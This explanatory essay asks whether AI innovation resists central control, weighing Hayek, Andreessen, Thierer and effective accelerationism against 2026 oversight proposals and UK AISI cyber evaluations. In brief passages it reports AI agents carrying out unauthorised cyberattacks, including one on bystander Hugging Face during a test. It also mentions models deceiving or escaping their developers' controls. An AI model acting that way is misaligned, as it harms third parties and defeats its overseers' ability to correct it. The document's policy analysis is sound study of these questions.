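# Does AI innovation resist central control, and what would that mean for oversight?

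## What it means to say that AI resists central control

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that it resists central control, meaning that no single authority, or small group of authorities acting together, can decide who builds AI systems, which ones and how fast. Techno-optimists, who see technology and markets as the main source of human progress and want as few restraints on them as possible, often make this claim. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023, is probably the best known of them. Accelerationists, who want technological progress to go faster, often add that nobody could stop it. Advocates of oversight reply that a few firms with large data centres still make the most capable systems, and that a technology that is hard to control needs more watching.

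By the end of 2026 the dispute had practical consequences. In December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described AI systems that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. It also reported that the incoming Democratic Congress planned to legislate, while President Donald Trump preferred to let the industry police itself.

### How developers train and run a model

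A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set through training. For a language model, training starts with random weights and a huge amount of text. The model takes in a passage and predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a fragment of a word). A program measures the error, calculates which way each weight should move to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training use worked examples and rewards for successful answers to turn the text predictor into a model that can follow instructions or finish a programming job.

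Running the model, called inference, normally doesn't change its weights. The computer multiplies the user's text through the weights and produces the answer one token at a time.

A model's weights are files. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further, so control over the model depends a lot on whether the developer releases them. A draft statute by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, distinguishes hosted inference, in which users reach the model through a website or a software interface, from open-weights release, in which the developer lets people download the weights. A developer can switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

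Compute is the processing power that training and running consume. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and a common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single AI chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 475 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days if the work divided perfectly between them. This is why developers train large models in large data centres, and why some lawmakers favour a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or developer falls under a rule. Other lawmakers would set thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries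 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the term is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, once more capable ones appear. A rule for frontier models may therefore cover the same systems as a rule for models with a particular dangerous capability when both rules pass, but quite different systems two years later.

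### Control and oversight

Central control is the power to decide who may build AI systems, which ones they may build, and how fast. Suppose a law required companies to get a licence from an agency before starting a training run above a certain size. The agency would have central control over large models, because it could prevent one from being built by refusing the licence or merely by delaying it.

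Oversight is inspection, reporting, testing, audit and enforcement by bodies outside the developer. In California, for example, a developer of frontier models has fifteen days to tell the state's emergency services agency about a critical safety incident, but only one day if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings. KPMG's summary of the laws of California, New York and Illinois lists among such incidents a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. Under this kind of duty, the state learns what went wrong, and the company remains free to train its next model. How well the duty works depends on how it defines what must be reported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the European Union's equivalent rule may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026.

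Several American proposals of 2026 come close to the imagined licence:

- On which systems developers may build, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
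- On who may build them, Representative Pramila Jayapal would make every AI company obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need theirs from Congress itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that this is a framework and not yet an introduced bill.
- On how fast, the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing centre make companies keep within bounds on the growth of their models' capabilities, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.

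Other proposals fall between control and oversight. The MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues also describe, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, but not before training one. The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a bill that would mostly require testing, outside review and incident reports, but would also give the government a narrow power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

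A judge with the power to halt development can stop one dangerous model but cannot decide what the industry builds next year. Oversight may therefore include that power without amounting to central control, so showing that central control is impossible does not by itself show that oversight is impossible.

### Four premises

The claim that AI resists control rests on four premises, and a person can accept any one of them without the rest:

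1. AI moves faster than law.
2. Too many people in too many places can make it.
3. No authority knows enough to steer it.
4. Competition punishes whoever holds back.

The simplest reason to think AI resists central control is its speed. Legislatures take years to pass a statute, while the systems it describes change within months. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey says AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Yet the same draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. The speed of change seems to be a strong argument against detailed rules written in advance, but a much weaker one against a standing power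 to act.

The economist Robin Hanson estimates on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years, with a range of three to thirty. At tenfold, a task that cost $1,000 would cost $1 three years later. Hanson infers that the number of nations, firms and organisations able to "make, buy, or rent" powerful AI is rising fast, so that a regulator who wanted to restrain AI of a given power would have to watch ever more of them. But his figure measures the price of answers, not the price of training a new frontier model, so it supports "buy" and "rent" better than "make". TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence is that it could make us* makes the opposing point that, although nobody can stop people from writing code, training depends on scarce chips from a handful of companies.

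The knowledge premise has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that politicians do not understand AI. Rachel Jang, in *We can't regulate AI*, answers that they do not need to. She points out that in 1887 the US Congress required railroad fares to be "reasonable and just" without understanding steam engines, and argues that lawmakers can likewise regulate what AI does to people. The strong version derives from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the facts needed to plan an economy are dispersed among millions of people and that no centre can gather them. Better-informed officials would not solve this "knowledge problem". A follower of Hayek would probably add that no official can know what a reasonable railroad fare is. Ross, in *How Power Works*, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of complex systems. Such systems change constantly and unpredictably, so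 in his view no top-down authority can precisely understand or fix them.

Competition pushes both companies and states to keep developing AI. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Martin Wolf cites in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, sees two arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks the race with China largely explains why Washington leaves the companies alone. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the usual objection to a pause, which is that even a feasible one would not last because each country fears falling behind the other. Anthropic suggested international coordination to slow the whole industry, but AFP's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI* reports that nothing had come of it, as the companies raced one another for investment.

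This last premise can also support central control. If rivalry prevents restraint, an authority that covered all the rivals would remove the obstacle. Ferguson and Bill Gates both accept the competition premise and want more central control because of it. Ferguson treats an agreement between the United States and China as a necessary condition for controlling the companies. Gates, in remarks to *The Economist* relayed by 360.ru's *«Это не сработает»*, says that companies cannot slow down on their own and that governments must act together.

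### Three senses of "resists"

People who say that AI resists control may mean that control is impossible, that it is possible only by giving up too much, or that it is possible but wrong. Speakers easily switch between these claims, often in a single phrase such as "we cannot or should not", but each claim needs a different kind of support.

If control is impossible, no authority could achieve it, even with full public backing and a willingness to pay. The Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that "there's no hope of global regulation of anything any more" because technology companies still act globally and states do not. Some people go further and hold that technology develops along a largely fixed path whatever anyone chooses, a view called technological determinism. Kathryn Mueller, writing with Jang, finds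 a version of it behind the fear of losing a race to other countries, and replies that societies can and do refuse technologies. Claims that control is impossible are factual claims, so evidence about chips, costs and treaties can count against them.

If the claim is that central control is possible but harmful, judging it requires comparing that harm with the harm control would prevent. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, expects that an AI regulator would widen its scope until it covered most computer hardware and software, and that the regime would in effect require a world government. He does not call this impossible, and he allows that a bad enough problem can justify burdensome and unreliable remedies, so the answer depends on how likely and how harmful an escape of powerful AI would be. Others argue that control reduces invention. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in the IMF's *How the Battle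 for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025), contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled electronics city, with the decentralised experiments of Silicon Valley. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* blames federal licensing of the airwaves for decades of stagnant American broadcasting under three giant networks. Neither analogy concerns a technology whose own makers warn that it might kill people on a large scale, so they help more in estimating the harm from control than in deciding whether that harm is worth accepting.

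Someone who thinks central control is wrong would object to it even if it were cheap and effective, because they believe nobody should hold that much power over what other people may build. This objection rests on values such as pluralism and autonomy, so measuring data centres cannot settle it. It is still compatible with some rules. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an essay by Alex Chalmers, who cares about both values and proposes decentralisation within constitutional limits, with a body able to step in when things go wrong.

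### Three conclusions about oversight

From the claim that AI resists central control, people draw three different conclusions about oversight:

- Oversight is futile, since outside bodies cannot govern what they cannot control.
- Oversight is more urgent, since a technology that may slip out of control needs closer watching.
- Oversight must take another form, with less prescription from the centre and more disclosure, learning and revision.

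In 2026 the Financial Times columnist argued flatly that regulating AI is futile, and added that we do not know enough even to push for regulation. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, argues for urgency; she told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also argues for urgency, and in AFP's report he compared the unregulated industry to a Formula One car at night, perhaps without brakes. More than 1,300 AI company employees broadly agree and, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, signed a July statement asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. Bailey, in the AEI report, wants a different form of oversight, starting with compulsory transparency. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How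 to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, ask regulators for humility and continuous learning. Wolf, in The Irish Times, thinks governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail.

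## The techno-optimist case that regulators know too little and move too slowly

In the 1940s, when economists were disputing whether a state could plan an economy as well as markets could run one, Hayek argued that central planners would know too little to do it. Techno-optimists have since applied his argument to technology. They usually add that regulators move too slowly, so that even a regulator who understood today's AI would be out of date by the time a rule took effect.

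### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that the real problem for a society is how to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole. He concedes to the planners that a single mind with every relevant fact about what people want and what resources exist could work out the best use of those resources by pure logic. But each person holds only a few fragments of this knowledge, often incomplete and sometimes in conflict with other people's.

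Hayek accepts that a body of suitably chosen experts may well be best placed to gather scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which warehouse has surplus stock or which ship is about to sail half empty. Only people on the spot know such things, and the facts are often useful only briefly.

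Those people also could not simply send reports to a central office. To turn the reports into statistics, the office would have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Conditions also keep changing, and Hayek even says that economic problems arise only because of change. He concludes that the person on the spot must decide. That person knows very little about the rest of the economy, but prices provide a way to fit each decision to everyone else's.

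Hayek's example is tin (the figures here are invented). Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram. A canning company that could use another metal for the equivalent of $33 now switches, while a solder maker with no substitute below $60 keeps buying. Neither company needs to know that a mine has closed. The remaining tin goes to the buyer who can least do without it, even though no official knew what a substitute would cost either company. Demand for the substitute metal then raises its price too, and its users economise in turn.

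### Andreessen's version

Hayek thought that a central authority would lack most of the knowledge it needed, but Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that the centre "knows nothing". He describes the market as a discovery machine, in which sellers try things and must learn or leave the market if buyers refuse what they offer. In his view, a central institution does not face this pressure, so nothing forces it to correct its mistakes.

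He then applies the same reasoning to technology, which he considers the only lasting source of growth. New technology lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend on other things, and their new demands give inventors new problems to solve. He calls this loop the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. A regulator who holds back a technology therefore interrupts a search whose results no one can foresee. This part of his case does not rely on technological determinism. He thinks people can slow AI down, and he is angry at those who want to.

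His main historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. The example illustrates his argument that caution does hidden harm. If a reactor leaks, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody can identify the people who would have breathed cleaner air if the country had built more reactors. Officials therefore have reason to fear visible harm more than invisible loss, and will probably err on the side of caution.

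He thinks the invisible loss from slowing AI is the deaths it could have prevented, such as those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that any slowing "will cost lives", and he calls such deaths a form of murder. Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI could end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The second objection is weaker now, because the pause that Sanders and Casar propose would presumably affect medical researchers who use general-purpose models.

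The first question matters more, and a little arithmetic shows why. If AI would save *b* lives a year, a delay of *t* years costs *b* × *t* lives. Andreessen stops there. But a delay might also reduce the probability of a disaster that kills *N* people. If it reduces that probability by *d*, it saves *d* × *N* lives in expectation, so a delay costs lives on balance only if:

*b* × *t* > *d* × *N*

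Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and regulation delays it by one year. Counting lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. For a disaster that kills ten million, it would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 10. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how many people the disaster might kill and how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

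Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society, so he would presumably put *d* close to zero. He may be right, but the knowledge problem doesn't support that estimate. If anything, it gives him reason to be less confident, since someone who doubts that any one person can know all the effects of a technology should also doubt that every slowdown causes more deaths than it prevents.

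### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, has turned similar ideas into a rule that a legislature could adopt, which he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* describes it as leaving people free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. The main difference from the precautionary principle is that whoever wants to stop a product has to show that it is dangerous, instead of the developer having to show that it is safe before releasing it.

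Thierer's rule allows more government involvement than Andreessen's language does. Somebody needs evidence to decide when a threat has become concrete and near-term, so a state that followed the rule would still want to test models or have someone it trusts test them.

Thierer has spent the past two years arguing over who should make AI law in the United States. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, he argued to a House of Representatives working group for a pause in rule-making. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to stop the states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That September Thierer testified to a House subcommittee that Congress must act promptly on a national framework and stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. In Pluribus News' *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*,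 he predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot rules.

Hayek's argument fits this programme awkwardly. Fifty states trying fifty rules are a decentralised experiment from which Congress might learn which rules work, while a single national framework centralises the decision. Thierer could reply that a company selling in every state has to obey all fifty rules at once, so the experiments all apply to the same companies. That is a fair point about the cost of compliance, and a reason to prefer one regulator to many, but it has no bearing on whether regulators can know enough.

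He opposes a powerful federal regulator too. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked the Sanders-Casar bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*. They expect the bill's open-ended pause and new cabinet department to damage innovation, national security and freedom of speech. They also argue that Sanders contradicts himself by proposing to fund public benefits from AI companies' returns while restricting those companies.

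Andreessen's message has changed little. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a conversation about the manifesto. When the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him in May to sell AI to the public, he called it a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image from the manifesto. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile in Spider's Web, complains that he gave no example of anything AI would help a listener do better.

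He has also given a more personal reason for distrusting central control. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes remarks he made in the last weeks of the Biden administration. He said officials had told him that two or three big companies would make AI under complete government control, and that investors should not fund AI start-ups. This is one participant's account, which he admits he partly paraphrased, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. If it is accurate, those officials wanted full central control.

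By 2026 his position had reversed. Spider's Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call his firm before doing anything related to AI, and that a former official thinks its chief lobbyist can in practice veto proposed rules. The White House denies this. Still, officials who know little about a technology have to learn from somebody, and the people who know most often have a financial stake in it. Officials' ignorance may leave an industry free, but it may equally make them dependent on whichever companies they call.

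### The speed of AI and the speed of law

Events of 2026 gave the argument from speed some striking numbers. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions and that people can solve. The best model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (It scored 99.9% with software designed around OpenAI's own features, but the lower figure is the one to compare with other companies' models.)

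Between those dates, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. Duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring and credit scoring, will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is fifteen months after Astra's score. In the United States, federal rules for frontier models were still proposals in December 2026, when Parekh (2026), in *AI*, asked who would write them and who would enforce them.

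The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has a better measure than a single test score. Its staff gave models a set of hacking tasks, estimated how long each would take a human expert, and calculated the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

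Over the draft SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow a little under fivefold if it doubled every eight months, and about fourteenfold if it doubled every 4.7 months. According to AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At the faster rate, a law drafted with that model in mind would, by the end of the delay, apply to models that could handle tasks of nearly four hours. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a law of nature. Still, a regulator's best estimate of the doubling time changed by almost half in three months, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write fixed numbers into a statute.

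The European delay, though, only partly reflects law failing to keep up, because the Union had already written the duties and then chose to postpone them. Those duties also concern particular uses of AI, and a puzzle score has little bearing on whether an employer should check a hiring system for bias. The Union's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

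Thierer's alternative may not be faster. Laws against specific abuses work through investigations and lawsuits, which come after the harm. Thierer told Pluribus News that constitutional challenges to the new chatbot laws would take years to sort out, and there is little reason to expect suits against AI companies to move faster. Regulators may know more after a learning period, but by then companies and customers may depend on the technology too much for anyone to change it easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

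### From planning an economy to overseeing a technology

Even if Hayek was right about planning, it may still be possible to oversee a technology, because oversight and planning require different knowledge. Hayek defines central planning as the direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan. A central planner must know what millions of people want and what each of them could do instead. A regulator that requires developers to report dangerous incidents needs to know much less. It has to describe the incidents well enough for developers to recognise them, and then read the reports.

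Hayek accepted rules of this general kind. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), published a year before the essay, he wrote that a state could ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without damaging competition, and that the only question was whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs. A ban on a poison applies to everyone and leaves manufacturers free to decide what to make instead, so officials can enforce it without a plan for the chemical industry.

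In the same book he recognised that prices can leave out harm to third parties, such as the smoke and noise of factories. If smelting a kilogram of tin does $5 of damage to the neighbours' health and the smelter doesn't have to pay for it, tin that sells for $30 costs society $35. The neighbours know about the harm, but the price doesn't reflect it, so the market that leads buyers to economise on tin when a mine closes gives nobody a reason to cut the fumes.

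David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks the market already deals with harm from AI. In a September 2026 post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that they would face enormous product liability if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably.

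Customers can punish a company only for harms that affect them or that they hear about. Sacks mentioned Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked it during a cybersecurity test, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Hugging Face was a bystander to that test, so no bargain between OpenAI and a buyer accounted for its losses. Liability can make a company pay such a victim, which adds the harm to the company's costs. But liability is a public rule that courts enforce, and it works badly if the victim cannot trace the attack or if the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

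Henry Farrell, a political scientist, doubts that Hayek belongs on Andreessen's side. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) recalls that Hayek attacked the followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon for what he called the "religion of the engineers". They believed that progress was bound to bring benefits, and that this entitled an elite to remake society on rational lines. Farrell finds the same faith in Andreessen's manifesto, with markets in place of the state. He says both groups dismiss present disagreements by appealing to a grand vision of the future, and treat their opponents as enemies of progress.

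Farrell's criticism seems right about the manifesto's tone, but it weakens the argument less. Andreessen denies being a utopian and says he wants to test ideas and let people make their own choices, which is close to Hayek. Farrell also admits that Hayek's position is complicated, since Hayek gave rich elites an important role in guiding an apparently decentralised society. Farrell's objection is stronger against the claim that technology will turn out well if everyone leaves the engineers alone. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, he replies that companies make a political decision when they choose whether to use AI to help, replace or watch workers, and that the benefits spread only when the people affected have enough power to insist on it.

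Market concentration is another difficulty for a Hayekian defence of the AI industry. Hayek argued for competition among many separate planners, and he described monopoly as a halfway house to central planning. Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. If he is right, leaving frontier AI to the market means leaving many decisions to two companies, whose managers also lack the dispersed knowledge of everyone their models will affect.

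The knowledge problem does count against some proposals for AI. An agency that approved or refused each advanced system, as Sanders and Casar propose, would have to predict what people might do with a system nobody has used yet. That is much closer to central planning than banning a poison is. A compute threshold also resembles the statistics Hayek distrusted, because it lumps together models that used similar amounts of compute but may differ greatly in ability. Testing individual models would avoid that problem, provided a public body can do it competently.

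### What the UK learned about Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's work in the spring of 2026 is a good test of whether it can. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested its hacking skills. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

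A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also built simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around technology that runs industrial equipment.

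In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it will succeed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% for six. These ranges overlap so much that the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is firmer evidence that the newer version could do something AISI had not seen before.

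The tests were also easier than real attacks often are. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence on Mythos, reports that sceptics have a related doubt, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release did not lead to a catastrophe.

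Hayek's distinction between kinds of knowledge fits these results well. Experts can find out in a laboratory whether a model can carry an attack through 32 steps. Whether it could break into a particular hospital depends on which updates the hospital has skipped and who is watching its network that night, and the hospital's own staff are far more likely to know those things. In line with this distinction, AISI advises organisations in general to install updates, restrict access and keep good logs, and leaves each of them to apply that advice to its own machines.

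Keeping up with new models is harder. AISI published its first results in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, much faster than any legislature could have acted. But by May, its set of shorter hacking tasks could barely distinguish the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process on each. The institute is now building harder tests with active defenders. A public body can apparently learn about as fast as the industry moves, but only if it keeps replacing its tests.

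A public body also needs access to the models. Unless evaluators work inside the company, it sees only the versions the developer shares. AISI received and tested the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If it had received only the April version, it would have continued to believe that no model could complete "Cooling Tower".

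## The accelerationist case that AI progress cannot be stopped

Andreessen is angry with people who want to slow AI because he thinks they might succeed. Many accelerationists doubt that anyone could, because they believe that physics or economic incentives push technology forward so hard that governments can at most delay it. If they are right, central control would fail even if the authority had all the knowledge Hayek thought it must lack.

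### Effective accelerationism

The best-known accelerationists of recent years call their position effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members include many people who worry about AI. Two founders of e/acc wrote under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware that exploits thermodynamics, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

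*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in food. After it is used, it ends up as heat, and entropy (roughly, disorder) has increased. England found that, all else being equal, matter that receives free energy from outside is more likely to end up in arrangements that absorb more of that energy and turn it into heat.

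Jezos and bayeslord argue that the universe favours life, because living things capture free energy and make copies of themselves that capture more. Intelligence, in their view, helps living things find resources faster than evolution alone could. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms", made up of many people, that compete for resources in a similar way. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it sends resources to the companies and states that are most useful to civilisation.

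Their main argument against central control comes from biology. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection relates the speed at which a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. In its simplest form:

rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose half of an industry, by size, grows by 10% a year and the other half does not grow. The average growth factor is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so the average rises by about 0.0024 in a year as the growing companies gain share. If one half instead grows by 15% and the other shrinks by 5%, the average is still 1.05, but it rises four times as fast. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a regulator who makes companies more alike slows the improvement of the whole economy.

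Fitness in this sense is only growth, though. A smelter that pays nothing for the damage from its fumes will probably grow faster than one that pays, and under the formula this is an improvement. Variety may well help an economy adapt, but the theorem gives no reason to think people will like what the economy adapts to.

They also argue that officials rely on crude models of what an intervention will do, and that even complete surveillance would not help, because society is a chaotic system that no model simple enough for a person to understand can capture. This goes further than Hayek, who conceded that a mind with all the relevant facts could work out the best plan. Their last complaint, that a hierarchy fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt, is a good reason to worry about central control and does not depend on thermodynamics.

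A footnote credits Nick Land, the philosopher from whom Andreessen took "techno-capital", with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s Land described capital as something like an alien mind that assembles itself out of human society and has no lasting need for humans. Jezos and bayeslord are much more cheerful but keep part of this view. They call the end point the "technocapital singularity", profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and expect consciousness to leave biological bodies in order to spread to the stars. Andreessen defends AI by what it will do for people, which someone who accepts this part of e/acc has less need to do.

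### From physics to advice

Most of the *Notes* presents a view of how matter, life and markets behave. It moves from description to advice when it says that e/acc aims not only to acknowledge the principle of adaptation but to "help its acceleration". Nothing in England's equations makes such help desirable. That conclusion needs a further premise, that whatever thermodynamics favours is good, which the *Notes* never argues for. Instead it talks of following the "will of the universe", which makes a statistical tendency sound like an instruction.

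*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* replies that nature also tended towards infant death, and people were right to resist it. It adds that someone who has fallen out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to speed up technology, the tendency behind it cannot be very strong.

The physics is shaky as well. England's result gives the odds that a system will end up in one state and not another, and these odds depend on four things:

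- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium;
- how easily the system could return from each state to where it started, which reflects how many steps the change takes;
- how much energy the system dissipates, on average, on the way to each state;
- how consistent that dissipation is across the different paths to each state.

Jezos and bayeslord rely on average dissipation and mostly ignore the theory's other quantities, which nobody can calculate for anything as complicated as a planet. Dissipation alone predicts very little. A patch of soil turns sunlight into heat whether or not a tree grows on it. Mercury is smaller than Earth but much nearer the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. Since average dissipation doesn't distinguish a living planet from a lifeless one, it can hardly be used to show that Congress is powerless over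 AI.

Jezos and bayeslord do not quite claim that AI progress cannot be stopped. They call accurate control of a complex society "practically impossible", but they also complain that over-regulation slows progress, which it could not do if no one could control progress. Their text supports the claim that control is harmful much better than it supports the claim that control is impossible.

### Replies to the slowdown calls of 2026

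Accelerationist replies showed the same tension when people inside the industry began asking for ways to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the July statement as a request for Washington's help in building a slowdown plan. The full text, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is milder. The signatories wanted the means to slow automated AI development later, "the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he proposed an antitrust waiver to let AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress.

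The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics of the July statement complained of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. They also asked why companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. Sacks, who opposes new rules but did not found e/acc, made this last point in the post that Townhall reproduces, writing that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for Anthropic and OpenAI to agree not to build it. His suggestion seems inconsistent with the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped.

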